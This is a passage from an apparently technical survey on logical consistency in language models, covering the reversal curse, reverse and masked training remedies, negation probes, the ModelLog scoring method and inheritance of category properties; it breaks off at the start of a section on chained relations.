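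GPT-4 named the child for only a third of the pairs for which it had already named the parent, so comparing 79% with 33% understates the gap. One weakness of the experiment is that a parent may have other children, whom the model could correctly name instead, though the ten attempts reduce this problem. Another is that OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private individuals, but Llama-1 models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child. The researchers could not inspect the training data of any of these models, so they call the result tentative evidence. They hypothesize that few texts start with a celebrity's parent and go on to the celebrity.

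### Three failures that look alike

A model can fail on a reversed question for different reasons. It may be unable to recall A when given only B, even though it can recall B when given A. It may lack the rule that "B is A's mother" implies "A is B's child". Or it may treat an asymmetric relation as symmetric, for example by concluding from "B is A's mother" that A is B's mother.

Researchers can separate recall from knowledge of the rule by putting the fact in the prompt, so that the model doesn't need to retrieve it from its weights. Berglund and colleagues did this for their invented people with prompts that gave three worked examples, then stated a fact in one order and asked about it in the other. They tested four sizes of GPT-3 in both directions, and accuracy was 100% in seven of the eight tests and 97% in the other. A model that scores zero on the reversed question after training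 on a sentence can therefore usually answer it when the sentence is in the prompt.

When the prompt states a fact, a correct answer about its inverse is limited evidence that the model knows the rule, because the model can often copy the name from the prompt. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, acknowledge a similar shortcut in their own tests. They also found that GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, correctly completed only 6% of inverse relations in prompts such as "A is the father of B. B is the son of". After further training on 50,000 small synthetic family graphs, it reached 99%. Small models can therefore lack the rule, and can learn it from enough examples.

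Some measures of symmetry do not show why a model fails. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (2024) describes a symmetry score that Mruthyunjaya and colleagues proposed in 2023. For a pair in a symmetric relation, such as two siblings, the score measures how likely a model is to name each one when asked about the other. A low score could mean that the model does not treat "sibling of" as symmetric, or only that it cannot recall one of the names. The same ambiguity arises in the knowledge graph that Hu and colleagues extracted from GPT-4o-mini when it links one spouse or sibling to the other but not the reverse.

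Efeoglu and Paschke (2026), in *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models*, focused on the meaning of relations, giving five open models 5,457 multiple-choice items covering 27 inverse relation labels, such as "mother" and "child". The models showed systematic asymmetries in classifying inverse relations, and adding a description of the relation did not consistently help. Performance could also change when real entities were replaced with invented or masked ones. The direction of "mother" does not depend on who the mother is, so this suggests that the models partly relied on the names.

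*Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) questions whether we should expect models to reverse sentences, arguing that swapping the two sides of an ordinary sentence usually changes what it means. Someone who likens mental illness to physical illness, for instance, is making a different point from someone who likens physical illness to mental illness. This is a fair objection to the slogan "A is B", but less so to the experiments, which used descriptions meant to fit one person and questions about named family relations. Inverting a relation still requires care, because if A is the father of B, then B is A's child, but B is A's son only if B is male.

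### Why learning one direction does not teach the other

Berglund and colleagues sketch a possible cause. When a model trains on "A is B", the update makes B more probable after A, possibly by adding information about B to the model's representation of A. Adding information about A to the representation of B would help with later questions, but it does not improve the prediction that the update is based on.

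Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, prove a version of this for a transformer with a single layer. ("Autoregressive" means that the model predicts each token from the ones before it.) Suppose the model trains on facts such as "Alice's husband is Bob". What it learns goes into one table of weights, $W$, with a column for each person as input and a row for each person as answer. Given a person $s$ and a relation $r$, the scores of all possible answers are

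$$\text{scores}(s, r) = \tfrac{1}{2} W z_s + \tfrac{1}{2} W z_r$$

where $z_s$ and $z_r$ are the vectors that represent the person and the relation, and $W z_s$ is simply the column for that person.

Answering "Who is Alice's husband?" requires a large weight in Alice's column and Bob's row, while answering "Who is Bob's wife?" requires one in Bob's column and Alice's row. But Bob appears in the training data only as an answer, never as an input, so no training example depends on his column.

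The proof then uses an earlier result about gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Among the tables that fit the training examples by a given margin, gradient descent favours the one with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of size that is the sum of the matrix's singular values. Weights in Bob's column would not improve the fit, so the smallest table leaves them at zero. All the wives then get the same score as answers to the question about Bob. If Carol is any other wife in the data,

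$$\text{score}(\text{Alice} \mid \text{Bob, wife}) - \text{score}(\text{Carol} \mid \text{Bob, wife}) = 0$$

This matches the result for GPT-3, which gave the correct name no more probability than a random one.

The theorem depends on strong simplifying assumptions. It fixes the model's attention so that the person and the relation always get equal weight, and it sets the vector for "wife" to the exact negative of the vector for "husband". The second assumption builds the link between the two relations into the model. The model still cannot answer the reversed question, so its failure in this setting comes from recall rather than from lacking a rule that links the relations.

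The study by Zhu and colleagues tests the same distinction by experiment. They generated text about synthetic families, with inverse relations such as father and son, symmetric relations such as friend and spouse, and each person's job. They trained small models on this text from scratch. The training families included both directions of every family relation, so that the models could learn the rules. For 500 further families, the text gave only one direction, such as "A is the father of B". The researchers could then vary separately whether a question required inversion and whether it went against the order of the text:

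| Question after "A is the father of B" | Answer | Requires inversion | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is the father of whom? | B | No | Same as in the text |
| Who is the son of A? | B | Yes | Same as in the text |
| Who is the father of B? | A | No | Reversed |

With suitable training, the models correctly answered more than 95% of questions such as "Who is the son of A?", which they should fail if they could not invert relations. Their accuracy was far lower on questions in the reversed order, even those that used the same relation as the text. Symmetric relations, which do not require a different word, showed the same gap as inverse ones. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the failure comes mainly from left-to-right order, not from an inability to invert relations.

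The models needed many varied examples to learn the rules. The researchers tested them on people who appeared only in the prompt. After training on 10,000 families, the models completed 13.5% of inverse relations correctly if the training text described each family in one way, and 95% if it described each family in ten ways.

The evidence that order matters is strong in this setting because the comparison holds the rule constant. But the models were small and the text came from templates. Zhu and colleagues did not compare the two orders in a model pretrained on ordinary text, so they do not claim that order explains the failures of such models.

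### Training on both directions

The most direct remedy is to give the model text in both orders. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that more ordinary text will not be enough, because most facts are rare and may never appear in the reverse order, even in trillions of tokens. They therefore train the model on each text twice, once as written and once reversed, while keeping chosen parts such as entity names in their normal order. They report that the resulting model does far better on reversal tasks than a standard model trained with the same amount of computation, and better on standard tasks than one trained on the same amount of data.

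*RECALL* (2025) argues that success after training on reversed facts is not real generalisation. In its experiment, an eight-layer transformer was trained on simple facts in one direction and on half of them in reverse as well. It could not infer the reverse of the other half. When the researchers added reversed copies of all the facts, the model scored 100%, but it had then seen every fact during training in the direction tested. The paper concludes that models trained to predict the next token cannot learn to reverse facts from examples.

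The identity bridge of Ma and colleagues is evidence against so general a conclusion. It adds sentences that contain no new facts, such as "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". Bob is now also an input, so his column affects the training. For one couple, a simplified version of the table looks like this, with columns for Alice and Bob as inputs and rows for Alice and Bob as answers:

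$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & x \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The forward fact supplies the 1 at the lower left, and the identity sentences supply the two 1s on the diagonal. The weight for the reversed question is $x$. For $x$ between 0 and 1, the nuclear norm is $\sqrt{5 - 2x + x^2}$, which falls from 2.24 at $x = 0$ to 2 at $x = 1$. The table with the smallest nuclear norm that fits the training data therefore has $x = 1$, although no training sentence states the reversed fact. Ma and colleagues prove for their one-layer model that the correct answer then gets the highest score.

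The method works less well in a real language model. The researchers fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 randomly matched couples, and separately on 100 parent-child pairs. The model answered none of the reversed questions when trained on only the forward facts, and about half when the identity data was added. The plain sentence about Alice's name did not work, so the researchers had to replace it with "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeat each forward fact six times. The new sentence trains the model to give Alice as the answer to a question about a wife, although it never mentions Bob.

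Accuracy also depended on the length of the names. It was nearly 100% for one-token names, which were numbers, about 50% for two tokens, and 10% for three. The model also tended to copy the name in the question, answering that the wife of Bob is Bob. The method is not yet a practical remedy, since it works best when the names are numbers, but it shows that a left-to-right model can learn some reversed facts without being trained on them.

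Other remedies change what the model is trained to predict. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, which is trained to fill in blanks. In one reversal test, GLM scored about 80% and Llama scored 0%. The paper's fine-tuning method, BICO, raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested two kinds of training on masked text. One used BERT-style masked models. The other used a left-to-right model, with a masked copy of each sentence placed before the complete one. If the copy hides A but contains B, B is already in the context when the model has to produce A. In each test, the training data stated many facts in both directions but the test facts only in the forward direction.

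| Test | Masked model | Left-to-right model with masked copies |
|---|---|---|
| Simple symbolic facts | 100% | 99.5% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% |

Ordinary next-token training scored close to 0%. The two columns cannot be used to tell which form of masking is better, because in the last two tests the masked model was BERT-large and the left-to-right model was Google's Gemma-3 4B. When the researchers stopped hiding A during training, so the models never had to predict it from a gap, accuracy fell to 0% for both models in all three tests.

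Diffusion language models also train by filling gaps. To generate text, they start with every position masked and fill in the positions over several steps, in any sequence. Zhu and colleagues trained one on their synthetic families and found almost no difference between the two orders, but they say its training was not yet mature and draw only a qualitative conclusion.

It is not obvious why this works. A model that trains on "Power is Knowledge" may have to fill in "____ is Knowledge", but the reversed question is "Knowledge is ____", with the gap on the other side. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, explain the transfer in a one-layer model. Let A be the missing word and B the visible one. The amount that B adds to the score of A is

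$$\alpha_{i,j} \, Y_{A,B}$$

where $Y_{A,B}$ is a stored weight for how strongly B suggests A, and $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the attention that the gap at position $i$ pays to B at position $j$. In the usual way of encoding positions, the position affects the attention but not the stored weight. Filling the gap in the first sentence increases $Y_{A,B}$, and the model can use the same weight for the second.

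The reversed question benefits only if the gap also attends strongly enough to B when B is on the other side. Jeon and colleagues prove that the attention scores for the two arrangements have a positive expected correlation, of at least 0.337 at distances of up to 50 tokens. The proof relies on a statistical assumption that they say nobody has established for practical models. Their experiments with two large diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, were consistent with the theory.

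Some diffusion models still show the reversal curse, and *DiffER* (2026) proposes a method to address it. The paper notes that earlier explanations are based almost entirely on left-to-right models, so it is unclear whether the curse comes from left-to-right training or from a more general limit on learning relations.

### One stored fact or two

A model that answers in both directions might store a single fact and use it either way, as in a knowledge graph, or it might have learned two separate associations, one from A to B and one from B to A. Coda-Forno and colleagues argue that their successful models learned two separate associations.

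One study compared the models' internal activations for a fact and its reverse, recorded at the point where each model produced the missing name. The two sets of activations were far apart, though they should be close together if the model used one representation for both. In the masked model, the reversed fact was about as far from the original as an unrelated fact was.

A regular operation could still connect two distant representations, just as a roughly constant offset separates some word representations of male and female terms. To test for this, the researchers subtracted the activations for each reversed fact from those for the original and trained a linear classifier to recognise these differences. The classifier could not distinguish them from differences between unrelated facts in the left-to-right model, and in the masked model it mainly confused them with differences between two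 facts about the same A. Neither model showed a linear operation for reversing a fact, though the researchers note that a nonlinear one remains possible. The distance measurements are also averages over only 20 facts.

This is compatible with the shared weight in Jeon and colleagues' theory. The model uses the weight $Y_{A,B}$ for questions that give B and ask for A, wherever the gap appears, and a different weight, $Y_{B,A}$, for questions that give A and ask for B. If large models work in a similar way, training in both directions can make a model's answers agree without giving it one stored fact that both answers come from. Later training could then change one association without changing the other.

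### Recent models on facts from Wikipedia

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A direct question gives the entity that comes first in the article and asks for the later one, while a reverse question gives the later entity and asks for the first. They first checked whether a model had stored each fact by giving it the article up to the answer and asking it to continue the text or answer a question. By this test, GPT-5 and the Gemini-3 models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts.

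Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. Reverse questions were harder for every model except Gemini-2.5-Flash. Reasoning raised GPT-5's accuracy by about 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reverse ones, which reduced the gap from 9 points to 2. Changing only the phrasing had no significant effect on overall performance, just as it hardly changed GPT-4.1's accuracy on SimpleQA.

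The gap is much smaller than GPT-4's on celebrities' parents, but the two tests differ too much for the comparison to measure progress. Calderon and colleagues kept only facts for which both questions have a single answer, while a parent may have several children. Many celebrities' parents are also obscure, and rare facts are harder to recall even when a model has stored them. Gemini-3-Pro directly recalled 84.6% of its stored facts from the most-viewed fifth of the articles and 63.3% from the least-viewed fifth.

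When the researchers offered four possible answers, the reverse questions were no harder than the direct ones for any of the 13 models, and they were easier for nine. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have learned the association in both directions and only have trouble recalling it in one. But a model can answer a multiple-choice reverse question using only the forward association. For example, if the question is which band played its first concert at the Boardwalk club and Oasis is among the options, the model can choose correctly by recalling where Oasis first played.

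Written reasoning could help in the same way, if the model lists some Manchester bands and recalls where each first played. Calderon and colleagues consider whether the model infers the answer from other facts, but think it more likely that reasoning helps it retrieve the stored answer. In the models built for reasoning, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of those they had not stored. Checking candidates in the forward direction would produce a similar difference, because it works only if the model has stored the forward fact.

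## Negation, exclusion and category implications

Negation, exclusion and category implications are consistency rules that connect different statements. Negation means that if Cardiff is the capital of Wales, then "Cardiff is not the capital of Wales" is false. Exclusion means that if Paris is in France, it is not in Germany. A category implication means that if a corgi is a dog and every dog is a mammal, then a corgi is a mammal. A model breaks the first rule by affirming both a statement and its negation, the second by affirming that Paris is in France and that it is in Germany, and the third by affirming the premises but denying the conclusion.

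### Masked models and the word "not"

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, added "not" to each LAMA template by hand, so that "[subject] was born in ____" became "[subject] was not born in ____". This produced 42,867 negated sentences. They compared each model's top prediction for the original sentence with its top prediction for the negated one. No word can truthfully complete both, so a model is inconsistent whenever the two predictions match.

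In the largest group of facts, which covers relations where many subjects share an object, BERT-large picked the same word for a statement and its negation in 45% of pairs, and a version of the older model ELMo did so in 89%. BERT-large completed both "Birds can ____" and "Birds cannot ____" with "fly". It gave "Plato" a log probability of −1.5 in "Platonism is named after ____" and −0.24 in "Platonism is not named after ____". If the logarithms are natural, adding "not" raised the probability of "Plato" from about 22% to 79%. In most groups, adding "not" changed BERT-large's ranking of the whole vocabulary less than changing the subject did.

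A model can also avoid a match without handling negation well. BERT-large's overlap was only 0.3% for dates of birth, but Kassner and Schütze explain that sentences of the form "not born in 1641" are so rare that the predictions were often nonsense. For "The capital of [subject] is not ____", the top choices were words such as "listed" and "known", which are grammatical and lower the overlap but give no information about which city is the capital.

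Kassner and Schütze suspect that models do badly because negated sentences are much rarer than positive ones in training text. They trained a BERT model from scratch on an artificial language with equal numbers of both. The language had 200 subjects in ten groups. Members of a group shared their properties, and a subject who "is good" also "is not bad". For 30% of the subjects, the training text contained only the positive sentences or only the negative ones. The model correctly completed about 90% of the sentences it had seen, but only about 20% of the missing ones. Rarity cannot explain this failure, because negated sentences were as common as positive ones. When the researchers trained the model further to label sentences as true or false, it labelled 100% of the unseen ones correctly. This suggests that the model could learn negation from labelled sentences, although it had not learned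 it by filling gaps in text.

### How ModelLog scores a rule

Counting matches works for negation, but an implication allows some combinations of answers and forbids others. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) proposes ModelLog, a general method that scores any logical rule from a model's token probabilities. The paper's test suite, ProbCT, applies ModelLog to negation, exclusion, implication and transitivity.

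The method first has to turn the probability of a word into the probability that the model accepts a statement. These differ because many words can continue a sentence acceptably. After "A golden retriever is a ____", a model may divide its probability between "dog", "breed", "friendly" and dozens of others, so "dog" could get 5% even if the model has no doubt that a golden retriever is one. ModelLog therefore raises the odds of the word according to how many plausible alternatives it has:

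$$\frac{P(\text{accept})}{1 - P(\text{accept})} = e^{C} \cdot \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the word, and $C$ is the entropy of the nucleus, the smallest set of top-ranked words that together have, for example, 95% of the probability. The factor $e^C$ is roughly the number of plausible continuations. If there are 20 equally likely continuations, each has a probability of about 5%, and the formula gives it an acceptance probability of about one half. A word thus counts as accepted if it is at least about as likely as a typical plausible continuation.

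Richardson and colleagues illustrate this with "A computer is not an ____" and "A computer is an ____". A small model gave "airplane" a probability of 0.0055 in the first sentence, which had about 53 plausible continuations, and 0.00003 in the second, which had about 61. From these inputs, the formula as stated gives acceptance probabilities of 0.23 and 0.002, but the paper prints 0.58 and 0.001. The true sentence, "A computer is not an airplane", scores higher either way, though it exceeds the acceptance threshold of one half only with the printed figures.

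The second step, weighted model counting, lists every combination of accepted and rejected statements, multiplies the probabilities within each combination, and adds up the combinations that obey the rule:

$$P(F) = \sum_{I \text{ obeys } F} \;\; \prod_{i \text{ accepted in } I} P_i \prod_{i \text{ rejected in } I} (1 - P_i)$$

Take the implication "if this is a dog, it is a mammal", and suppose the model accepts the premise with probability 0.8 and the conclusion with probability 0.6. Only one of the four combinations breaks the rule:

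| Premise | Conclusion | Probability | Obeys the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Accepted | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | Yes |
| Accepted | Rejected | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | No |
| Rejected | Accepted | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | Yes |
| Rejected | Rejected | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | Yes |

The rule scores 0.48 + 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.68, or equivalently 1 − 0.8 × 0.4.

A score of 0.68 looks respectable, but an implication is easy to satisfy by accident. If every statement had a probability of one half, three of the four equally likely combinations would obey the rule, so the chance level is 0.75. ModelLog's third step corrects for this:

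$$\rho = \frac{P(F) - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}} = \frac{0.68 - 0.75}{1 - 0.75} = -0.28$$

A perfect score is 1, a score at chance is 0, and this example scores below chance. The model passes the test for a pair of statements if its score is above chance, and the paper's pass rates are the share of examples the model passes.

A model can pass even when its two probabilities are inconsistent. Every dog is a mammal, so the probability that something is a mammal can never be lower than the probability that it is a dog. A model that gives the premise 0.3 and the conclusion 0.25 violates this, yet it scores 1 − 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.775 and passes. A score below chance, however, always means that the model gave the conclusion a lower probability than the premise. If the conclusion is at least as probable as the premise, then $P_1(1-P_2)$ is at most $P_1(1-P_1)$, which never exceeds 0.25, so the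 score cannot fall below the chance level of 0.75.

### Negation and exclusion in base models

ProbCT's examples are fixed templates filled with facts from two public knowledge bases, WordNet for categories and YAGO for places and other named entities. A language model removed examples that were ungrammatical, ambiguous, obscure or false. Two people checked samples of 50 candidates per test, and each agreed with at least 88% of the examples the model had kept.

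Richardson and colleagues ran the tests on twelve base models, meaning models that have learned to predict text but have had no further training as chat assistants. The table gives pass rates for the smallest and largest in each family:

| Model | Negation | Category exclusion | Spatial exclusion | Implication | Transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 18.5% | 48.7% | 18.5% | 79.7% | 81.0% |
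| Gemma 3 12B | 19.2% | 54.7% | 23.8% | 45.2% | 40.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.1% | 64.0% | 31.5% | 68.7% | 52.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.7% | 60.0% | 16.1% | 50.0% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 17.2% | 58.2% | 9.1% | 82.8% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 20.9% | 65.9% | 12.6% | 64.1% | 56.4% |

The negation test requires the model to accept exactly one of two statements, such as "A golden retriever is a dog" and "A golden retriever is not a dog". If the acceptance probabilities are $a$ and $b$, the corrected score simplifies to

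$$\rho = -(2a - 1)(2b - 1)$$

This is positive only if one probability is above one half and the other below. Each of the twelve models passed between 16% and 23% of the negation examples, so in roughly four cases out of five they accepted both statements or neither. Model size made almost no difference. Richardson and colleagues also tried two other choices of $C$, and the pass rates stayed between about 8% and 23%.

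Accepting both a statement and its negation is a contradiction, but accepting neither is not necessarily one. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) uses a negation rule with three labels, under which the negation of an "unknown" statement must also be "unknown". A model with no information about an obscure animal would obey that rule by accepting neither statement, but it would fail ProbCT's rule. The pass rate does not distinguish this failure from a contradiction.

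In some of the passing pairs, the model also accepted the false statement and rejected the true one. Richardson and colleagues ran a second analysis with the correct labels to test whether a model accepts what is true. Gemma 3 270M passed this version for only 7.5% of the negation examples, compared with 18.5% in the first analysis. Any pair for which it accepted the true statement and rejected the false one would pass both versions, so at least 11 of the 18.5 percentage points must come from pairs for which it did the opposite. For the 12B model, the minimum is about 5 of 19.2 points.

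The exclusion tests also require a model to accept exactly one of two statements, for example "A golden retriever is a mammal" and "A golden retriever is a reptile". Models did better on these, probably because both words complete the same sentence. If "mammal" takes most of the probability, little remains for "reptile". The same should hold for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", but the spatial pass rates were much lower and depended heavily on the choice of $C$. Gemma 3 12B passed 23.8% of the spatial examples with the standard choice, 44.4% with the entropy of the full distribution, and 59.4% with a simple count of the words in the nucleus. Because the models' token probabilities were the same in all three calculations, the spatial result is weak evidence of what the models hold to be true. The negation result, however, is low whichever choice is used.

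### Why larger models pass fewer implications

Gemma's pass rate on implications fell steadily as model size increased, from 79.7% at 270 million parameters to 45.2% at 12 billion. Pass rates for Llama and Qwen also fell with size. The pattern was much the same for transitivity, which adds a second premise (a golden retriever is a dog, every dog is a mammal, so a golden retriever is a mammal), although Qwen3 14B did slightly better than the 8B model.

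Richardson and colleagues do not conclude that larger models reason worse. They find that larger models divide their probability differently between specific and general statements. For Gemma, the average probability of the premise rose from 0.53 to 0.70 between the smallest and the largest model, while that of the conclusion fell from 0.70 to 0.45. (The table with these averages gives slightly lower pass rates for the same models, 75.4% and 38.3%, without explaining the difference.)

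Another possibility is that small models pass because they do not accept the premise. An implication only fails if its premise holds, so a model that has never heard of golden retrievers cannot break the rule about them. Richardson and colleagues do not offer this explanation, but their figures support it. The version of the test with correct labels requires a model to accept both the premise and the conclusion, with a chance level of 0.25. Suppose a pair passes the implication test but fails this stricter one. Then

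$$P_1(1 - P_2) < 0.25 \quad\text{and}\quad P_1 P_2 \le 0.25$$

and adding the two gives $P_1 < 0.5$, so the model was more likely to reject the premise than to accept it. Gemma 3 270M passed 79.7% of the implications but only 39.5% of the stricter tests. At least 40% of all the examples, and thus half of its passes, therefore involved a premise that it did not accept. (With the lower pass rate of 75.4%, the minimum is 36%.) For the 12B model, the two rates are 45.2% and 40.7%, which guarantees fewer than 5% of such cases, though there could be more.

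On the stricter test, Gemma no longer declines with size, with 39.5% for the smallest model and 40.7% for the largest. Qwen is also about level, at 51.6% and 53.3%. But Llama still falls from 60.8% to 43.9%. Its average premise probability hardly changes with size, so a failure to accept the premises cannot explain this decline.

The format of the test may explain more. In the examples that the paper prints, the premise and the conclusion are two ways to complete the same sentence, such as "Ctenocephalides felis is a type of ____" (it is the cat flea):

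| Model | "flea" | "insect" | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.83 | 0.03 | −2.21 |

The larger model scores worse because it gives the more specific answer. Probability that goes to "flea" cannot also go to "insect", and the adjustment does not correct for this because it multiplies the odds of both words by the same factor. A model that becomes more confident in the exact category will therefore tend to look less consistent, even though it might still answer "yes" if asked whether the animal is an insect. The declining pass rates are good evidence about which words larger models are more likely to produce, but weak evidence that these models contradict the implications of their relational knowledge.

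ProbCT has other limits, most of which Richardson and colleagues acknowledge. It handles only single-token completions, so the implication examples fell from 1,049 to 514 for Gemma and to 369 for the other two families. Gemma's scores therefore come from a different set of examples. The method also multiplies probabilities from separate queries as if they were independent, even when the queries are closely related, such as whether something is a flea and whether it is an insect. All the models are base models, which most people never use directly.

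### Asking chat models what is not the case

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, ran a modern version of the 2019 experiment on chat models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. They asked the models ordinary questions and negated versions, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", using four forms of negation ("not", "n't", "never" and "by no means"). For the ordinary questions that a model answered correctly, they checked whether it gave the same answer to the negated version. A model that answers "Madrid" to both questions about Spain's capital contradicts itself.

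Averaged over all the benchmarks each model took, the eight models repeated their answer in 37% to 71% of cases. Two of the six benchmarks consist of factual questions, and four test logical reasoning or questions about images. The table gives the share of repeated answers on the factual ones:

| Model | PopQA | RippleEdits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.7% | 86.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59.2% | 85.9% |
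| Gemma 3 27B | 31.8% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44.7% | 56.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33.7% | 49.0% |

Larger Gemma models repeated their answers less often, unlike in the implication tests. But the two commercial models were no better than Gemma 3 27B on PopQA, and Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its correct answer for about half of the RippleEdits questions. When models changed their answer, the new one was nearly always in the right category, such as another city.

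*Which bird does not have wings* (2026) points out that a question like "who did not write Harry Potter?" has an enormous number of correct answers and is rarely meaningful in practice. Chat models learn from questions that people ask, so a model might treat the "not" as a slip and answer the likelier question without it. The repeated answer would then come from misinterpreting the request, and would not show that the model lacks confidence in the fact. Yoon and colleagues checked that their questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but people may still never ask such questions.

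Their analysis of the models' internals suggests that the models do register the negation. In Gemma 3 12B, "not" has three main effects on the later layers. Some components retrieve less information about the original answer, others strengthen the general category (a city), and a third group promotes one particular answer within that category, such as Paris. The same changes were present but weaker when the model repeated its original answer. One component that retrieves the answer reduced its attention to the relevant words from 36% to 9% when the model changed its answer, and from 38% to 17% when it did not. Doubling the effect of the third group in cases where the model had repeated its original answer stopped the repetition in about 41% of them.

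The model's favourite answer depends on the category, not on which answer the question rules out, so the model is more likely to err when the question rules out that favourite. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 53% of cases when the original answer was not the favourite, and in 34% when it was.

Models also repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues argue that a model has to suppress its original answer, and a confident answer is harder to suppress. If it used its knowledge to exclude the answer, greater confidence should help instead. On their account, a model can contradict itself about a fact because it knows the fact well. They also found that further training can considerably reduce these failures.

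### Negation in yes-or-no questions

A model asked to judge a statement only has to choose between "yes" and "no" rather than search for a wrong answer, but it can still contradict itself. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) reports that Llama-2-70B answered "true" to both "Is an albatross an organism?" and "Is an albatross not an organism?" It credits the example to *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues, 2024).

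But the second question is a poor test. English speakers often use a negative question to invite agreement, as in "Isn't an albatross a bird?", so "yes" can mean that it is one. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) warns that adding a negation to a question can encourage a model to agree with the person asking. Its main question forms therefore include matched pairs such as "Is it true that...?" and "Is it false that...?", which are less leading. It also compares "incorrect" with "not correct" to check whether a result depends on how the negation is worded.

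A model that answered "yes" to every question would break the negation rule every time but satisfy every implication, because it would always accept the conclusion. A test of implications alone would therefore miss a tendency to agree, just as it would miss a model that passes by rejecting the premises.

Negation also causes problems for methods that read a model's internal state instead of its answers. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), classifiers trained to detect true statements from Mistral-7B's internal state also worked on negated statements for four topics, but barely worked on them for a fifth, labelled "facts".

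### Properties that subcategories inherit

People also use category implications to extend new information. Someone who learns that dogs have a certain hormone will assume that corgis have it too. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2024) tested whether language models do the same, using invented properties in questions such as "Given that dogs are daxable, is it true that corgis are daxable?" A model could not have learned the answer in training, so it had to rely on how dogs and corgis are related. The design also avoids the competition between "flea" and "insect", because the model judges one statement at a time.

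Researchers gave four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 9 billion parameters 4,032 pairs of categories for each of two measures of similarity. In half of the pairs, the second category belonged to the first, as dolls belong to toys. In the other half it did not, and the researchers chose these pairs to include both similar and dissimilar categories. A model was right if it assigned a higher probability to "yes" than to "no" for members, and the reverse for non-members. The models were right for 79% to 90% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. They also mostly answered "no" when the question switched to a different invented property, which shows that they were not simply agreeing whenever the categories matched.

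The models' answers varied with similarity as well as category membership. The more similar two categories were, the higher the probability a model assigned to "yes". The rank correlation was 0.59 to 0.68 for a similarity measure derived from human judgements. By that measure, a bee is more similar to a typical bird (0.92) than a penguin is (0.82), so a model that relied only on similarity would extend a property of birds to bees before penguins. The models did not rely only on similarity, since on average they favoured "yes" for members of a category even when the similarity was low.

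These scores count two kinds of error equally, but only one of them conflicts with the implication. If birds are daxable and a penguin is a bird, a model that answers "no" for penguins has denied a consequence. If it answers "yes" for bees, it has made an unsupported guess but hasn't contradicted anything, since bees might be daxable too. Even the answer about penguins is open to some doubt, because the premise is "birds are daxable", not "all birds are daxable", and people accept that birds fly while knowing that penguins don't. Rodriguez and colleagues cite a 1998 study in which people were more willing to extend a new property of birds to robins than to penguins, although they agreed that both are birds. We should therefore expect some gradation in the responses of a model trained on human writing.

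When the properties are real, a model must also recall them, and its consistency can then depend on the language of the question. *Towards Robust Knowledge Representations in Multilingual LLMs* (2024) lists properties that every instance of a concept should have, asks a model about the concept and its instances in each of six languages, and counts conflicting answers. Most of the models had few conflicts in English but many in Hindi. Claude v1 Instant, for example, extended a property from a concept to its instance in English but not in Hindi. A model that follows this rule in one language may therefore not have learned it in a form that it can use in another. The paper suggests that the likely cause is the amount of training text in each language.

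## Chained relations and the consequences of edited facts

If X's mother is Y and Y was born in Z, then X's mother was born in Z. This is an example of composition, which combines two relations ("mother" and "place of birth") into a third. A program that searches a knowledge graph finds where X's mother was born by following one link and then the next, so the graph doesn't need to store that answer separately. Each link is called a hop, and the middle entity, Y, is called the bridge entity.

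A language model could answer in the same way, or it could have learned the combined answer as a separate fact, for example from a biography that says where someone's mother came from. The two possibilities are hard to tell apart until one of the facts changes, so researchers study composition together with editing.

### The compositionality gap

A model that can answer two simple questions may still miss the question that combines them. Press and colleagues called this the compositionality gap in 2022, after they tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models on two-step questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. The gap is the share of two-step questions that a model gets wrong, counting only those for which it answers both steps correctly when asked separately. With invented counts for 100 questions:

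| | Two-step answer right | Two-step answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
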